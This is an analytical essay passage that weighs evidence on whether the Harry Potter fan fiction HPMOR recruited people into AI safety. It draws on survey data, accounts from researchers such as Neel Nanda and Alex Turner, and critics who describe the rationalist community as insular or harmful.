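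The result is hard to interpret without the response rate. If all 1,500 winners answered, more than 750 of them gave the book full marks. If 150 answered, as few as 76 did, about one recipient in twenty. People who loved a very long book are also more likely to fill in a form about it than people who gave up in the first volume.

Even if every recipient had answered, the answers would have come from people who had chosen the book. The winners had applied for it, usually after seeing praise from well-known Russian scientists and critics. Some had already read it online and wanted a printed copy, and they might sincerely rate it 10 out of 10 even if receiving the copy had no effect on them.

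A rating also measures how much people liked the book, and someone can love HPMOR and still choose an unrelated career. To learn whether the book affected careers, the organisers would have to ask recipients what they now work on, when they first heard of AI safety and what they had planned before. Sixty medallists are few enough to contact individually. The organisers would also need to compare them with similar winners who never got the book, but medallists who asked for HPMOR may already have been unusually interested in these subjects.

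Yagudin's plan would have been better for this purpose because the recipients would not have selected themselves. He meant to give the book to everybody at a contest, whether they wanted it or not, which is also why critics disliked the plan. If the 2019 EGMO contestants did receive their sets, somebody could still compare their careers with those of the 2018 contestants.

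## Who came to AI safety through the story, and what critics say

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing longtermist work or considering it, and asked how they had got there. Longtermists try to improve the distant future, and AI safety is one of their main concerns. The foundation and its advisers chose people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and preferred those who had come to their notice since 2017.

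Respondents wrote a short "origin story" about how they first learned of EA or ideas close to it, usually rationality or the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity's survival. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, tagged each answer with its source. Most people got one tag, but about 15% got two or three, either because they did not make clear which source came first or because they had found several independently at about the same time.

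HPMOR had its own tag. Rose used it even when a friend had mentioned the story in passing, if the reader had then loved it, finished it and spent a lot of time on LessWrong. If the friend had contributed a lot to the experience, Rose tagged the answer "personal contact" instead. Rose reasoned that anyone could have played the friend's part, "while HPMOR has to be HPMOR", but admitted that the distinction might be ill-advised and inconsistent. A friend who recommends HPMOR could have recommended the Sequences instead, so the story may have been replaceable too.

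Because of the rule, only about 26% of respondents got the "personal contact" tag, although another person had played some part in 36% of first contacts. That was still the most common tag, so HPMOR's share was below 26%. HPMOR's share was somewhat higher than in the 2020 EA Survey, which was open, had about ten times as many respondents, and counted HPMOR under LessWrong. By the *EA Survey 2022*, fewer people said they had first heard of EA on LessWrong.

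The survey's timing probably made HPMOR look less influential than it was. Half the respondents had met these ideas in 2015 or later, when the story was ending or over. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, thought that most of the influences the survey recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, and that it missed many people who had been involved longer. Someone who read the early chapters in 2010 and was a well-known researcher by 2016 was unlikely to get an invitation.

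On average, respondents first heard of the ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. This mildly supports giving the book to teenagers, although people who are glad to have found something often wish they had found it sooner.

### Yudkowsky's writing as a whole

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability. They named their own top factors, then rated a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. Yudkowsky's works ranked in the top group on several measures, along with Bostrom's works, Peter Singer's works and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. CFAR and LessWrong scored high on some measures and much lower on others.

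This result covers all of Yudkowsky's writing, including the Sequences, not just HPMOR. It may also partly reflect how much respondents liked his work. Rose suspected that people who saw an organisation on a list sometimes answered the easier question of whether they liked it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth had named one influence among their top factors but preferred a different one when they saw the list.

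The survey's biggest limitation is that it mostly collected success stories. Open Philanthropy had no reason to invite someone who read HPMOR, went to one meetup and never came back. Respondents reacted negatively to the ten items that Rose classed as rationalist more often than to the others, though some of the ten were well liked. The people who complained had stayed involved, and those who left may have felt worse.

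### Researchers' own accounts

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to explain AI models' behavior by studying their internals. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled finding "this really good Harry Potter fan fiction" in about 2013, when he was 14 or so. He did not give the title, but the story led him to EA and to reading about AI safety, so it was almost certainly HPMOR. He found the arguments reasonable but did "absolutely nothing about this for a very long time".

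Nanda went on to study pure mathematics at Cambridge and interned at two trading firms, one of which offered him a job. A careers call with 80,000 Hours annoyed him because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety, but the adviser also put him in touch with established researchers, whose work made sense to him. After graduating in 2020, he took a year out for three AI safety internships. He did not much enjoy any of them, but they convinced him that there was useful work to do in the field. Anthropic then offered him a place on its interpretability team, and he fell in love with the subject.

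Nanda read the story about six years before he acted on it. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, an essay from his time at Anthropic, he says he began to take the problem seriously in his final year as an undergraduate, and he does not mention the fan fiction. The story may have prepared him to listen when the adviser nagged him. But a mathematician at Cambridge had other ways to encounter these ideas. In Rose's survey, the EA groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of the credit respondents gave to EA groups. If HPMOR did make the difference, its effect goes beyond his own career, because he has since mentored about 50 people.

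In LessWrong comments written before he started working on AI safety, Alex Turner agreed that HPMOR might be the best way to make somebody want to read the Sequences, which look forbidding at first. He thought readers would wonder what it would be like to think as clearly as Harry. Turner had not been a regular reader when he found the story, but he "got sucked in". He later had a set of volumes printed for his younger brother, who was about to start college, because he wished somebody had given him one at that age.

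Turner had already read several pieces about dangerous AI, but it took the long effort of reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to persuade him that he personally had to do something. He planned to spend his spare time during his doctorate on MIRI's reading list, and later became a research scientist on an AI alignment team at Google DeepMind. He thought that if he had been given *Superintelligence* a year earlier, he would have got stuck on the unfamiliar words, so the rationalist reading he did first may have mattered even though it did not change his plans. A survey would have to ask about both his first contact and what made him act to record the roles of HPMOR and *Superintelligence*.

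The evidence that the story drew people to AI safety is weaker for some of the names journalists connect with it. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, appears by name near the end of HPMOR. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported this and said that Yudkowsky wrote the story explicitly as a recruiting tool. The cameo shows that Yudkowsky knew of Shear, but not that the story brought Shear to AI or changed his views about it.

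### Scott Alexander's verdict

Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, once doubted that fan fiction was a good use of Yudkowsky's time. Yudkowsky was then almost the only person working full-time on what Alexander considered humanity's most pressing problem. In a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky had proved the doubters "wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before". Hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR, and Alexander still met MIT students who publicly credited an advisor for their work on AI safety but privately admitted that they did it because of the story. He thought HPMOR had probably won Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor".

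The students are better evidence than the billions because they told Alexander why they worked on AI safety, not just where they first heard of it. If they were hiding the real reason, other people may be hiding it too, and public accounts would understate the story's influence. But Alexander did not say how many such students he had met. He is also one of the people an HPMOR reader is most likely to seek out and confide in, while students who came to the field through a machine learning course have less reason to tell him.

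The half-joking dollar estimate assumes that HPMOR brought in researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If a gifted researcher's work is worth $10 million, it would take 300 such researchers to reach $3 billion. Alexander did not give a head count or a reason to think that they would all have done something else.

He was more careful with his own grant money, and explained in an earlier post why he had not funded a proposal to give copies to students in Bangalore. He believed that a surprising number of people had come to rationality and EA through the story, but the last attempt to distribute copies had made many people angry about spending charity money on fan fiction. He suggested that another donor pay first, and said he might buy out the donor's stake if somebody then showed the project had done good.

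*The end is nigh*, a review of the same book in The Spectator, gives a less flattering list of readers. It says Yudkowsky's fan fiction also inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and the activist known as Ziz, whose group faces accusations over a series of killings and suicides. Ellison and Ziz are no better as evidence against the story than the MIT students are as evidence for it, since one would need to know what the story changed in each case. People who credit HPMOR with every good career that followed it can't dismiss the bad ones as coincidence.

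### The community as a destination

Sonia Joseph read HPMOR at 14 and also went into AI research. In 2023 she described harm in the community to Bloomberg Businessweek. Her account alone cannot establish how common such harm is, but any measure of the story's success that counts readers who entered AI research would include her.

Her account is also relevant to the gifts of the book to teenagers. Olympiad organisers could look after the recipients during a contest, but not five years later, when a reader might move across the world to live and work among people the story had led them to admire. Anyone who gives the book as an introduction to a community has some responsibility for what that community is like.

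Duncan (2026) criticized the story as part of a longer indictment of that community, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. The essay appeared on 16 September, eight days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. Duncan called HPMOR a "recruiting pipeline" and listed it with psychological workshops that former participants had described as coercive. He argued that the public needs to know about the subculture that many of the people giving such warnings come from to judge how seriously to take them, because its alumni now staff AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund the work.

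In October, Gyges (2026) went further in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, arguing that a closed group around "a fan fiction author" is still the intellectual centre of AI safety, that everybody else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for it, and that these people should not make policy. Gyges also complained that people who get their ideas from Yudkowsky often play down his influence. Alexander's MIT students were doing this, though Alexander took it as a sign of how thoroughly Yudkowsky had won.

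### Who was selected

Duncan and Gyges have a good point about selection. HPMOR appeals to people who will happily read 660,000 words about a clever boy who sees what the adults have missed. Some go on to the Sequences and then to LessWrong, and most of those who find the argument about AI unconvincing drop out along the way. If a hundred of the people who remain agree that AI could end humanity, that is weaker evidence than if a hundred people had reached the conclusion separately.

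Nanda worries about this too. In his essay he imagines working on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about Alice, but joins in because he sees two people who believe it, and Charlie then sees three. Nanda therefore tries to distinguish the beliefs he reached by his own reasoning from those he holds because others do. In the 2025 interview he said the AI safety community should have more intellectual humility. He also won't say publicly how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because listeners would give his number more weight than his expertise justifies.

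Open Philanthropy's survey supports only part of the critics' account. Its respondents had arrived through friends, 80,000 Hours, philosophy classes, student groups and the popular blog Wait But Why, as well as through HPMOR and LessWrong. No single person had introduced more than two of them, which is evidence against the idea that one author's circle recruited everybody. But many of these routes were connected. For example, Wait But Why's article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom, and its article on careers referred readers to 80,000 Hours. The foundation had also found its respondents through people it already knew, so a survey of everyone who works on AI safety might have found more people with no ties to this network.

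Gyges's smokescreen claim is much harder to test, because Gyges can count even a researcher who has no connection to Yudkowsky but reaches similar conclusions as part of the smokescreen. A fairer response to a narrow field is to give less weight to agreement among its members and more to their arguments and experiments, and to ask competent outsiders to check both. But the AI professor David Krueger told the newsletter Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had written the field off as "very fringe".

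### Whether the origin makes the claims false

The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou subtitled *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, his review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, "AI doomerism as fan fiction". Taken as a historical claim, this would have the order wrong, because the story brought people to an argument that already existed. Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, and Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips in 2003, seven years before the first chapter of HPMOR.

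Even if the argument had first appeared in the story, that would not make it false. Whether a very capable AI would pursue aims its makers did not intend depends on how people build and train it, and researchers can study that regardless of who first raised the question. The Spectator's reviewer made a more relevant criticism by calling the book's argument urgent but "not well developed", and critics who think the argument is weak can say which step fails.

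The origin matters more to people who cannot check the argument themselves. Most voters and legislators have to decide whom to believe, and they can reasonably ask where the experts come from, who pays them and how they have treated people. Duncan's essay is mainly about this kind of trust, so it does not depend on the bad argument. A poor record is a reason to look for a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

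### Whether it also helped to build AI

Some people think that Yudkowsky's warnings hastened the technology he fears. In posts from February 2023, reproduced by Gyges, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Transformer's *Book Review* likewise called the warnings "intoxicating" and cited Greg Brockman, who later helped found OpenAI, as an example.

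Altman and Transformer were writing about Yudkowsky and his warnings, not about HPMOR. According to Gyges, the help for DeepMind was an introduction to Peter Thiel, which did not depend on the story. Any contribution HPMOR itself made to AI development would have come mainly through readers who went to work at AI companies. Nanda and Turner both did, as safety researchers. *What just happened?*, a critical history posted on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic redirected "alignment research" towards making their models more capable. If that is right, some of the recruits whom HPMOR's admirers count as successes may have made the problem worse.

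Nanda does not think safety research is bad just because it makes models more useful. He told 80,000 Hours that its purpose is to make models do what people want, which customers want too, so he would be more suspicious of safety work with no practical use. He asks whether a project helps safety more than general capabilities. He also doubts that companies would do all of this work anyway, because they tend to fix faults quickly by adding training data, and he does not expect that to work on a model that deceives them.
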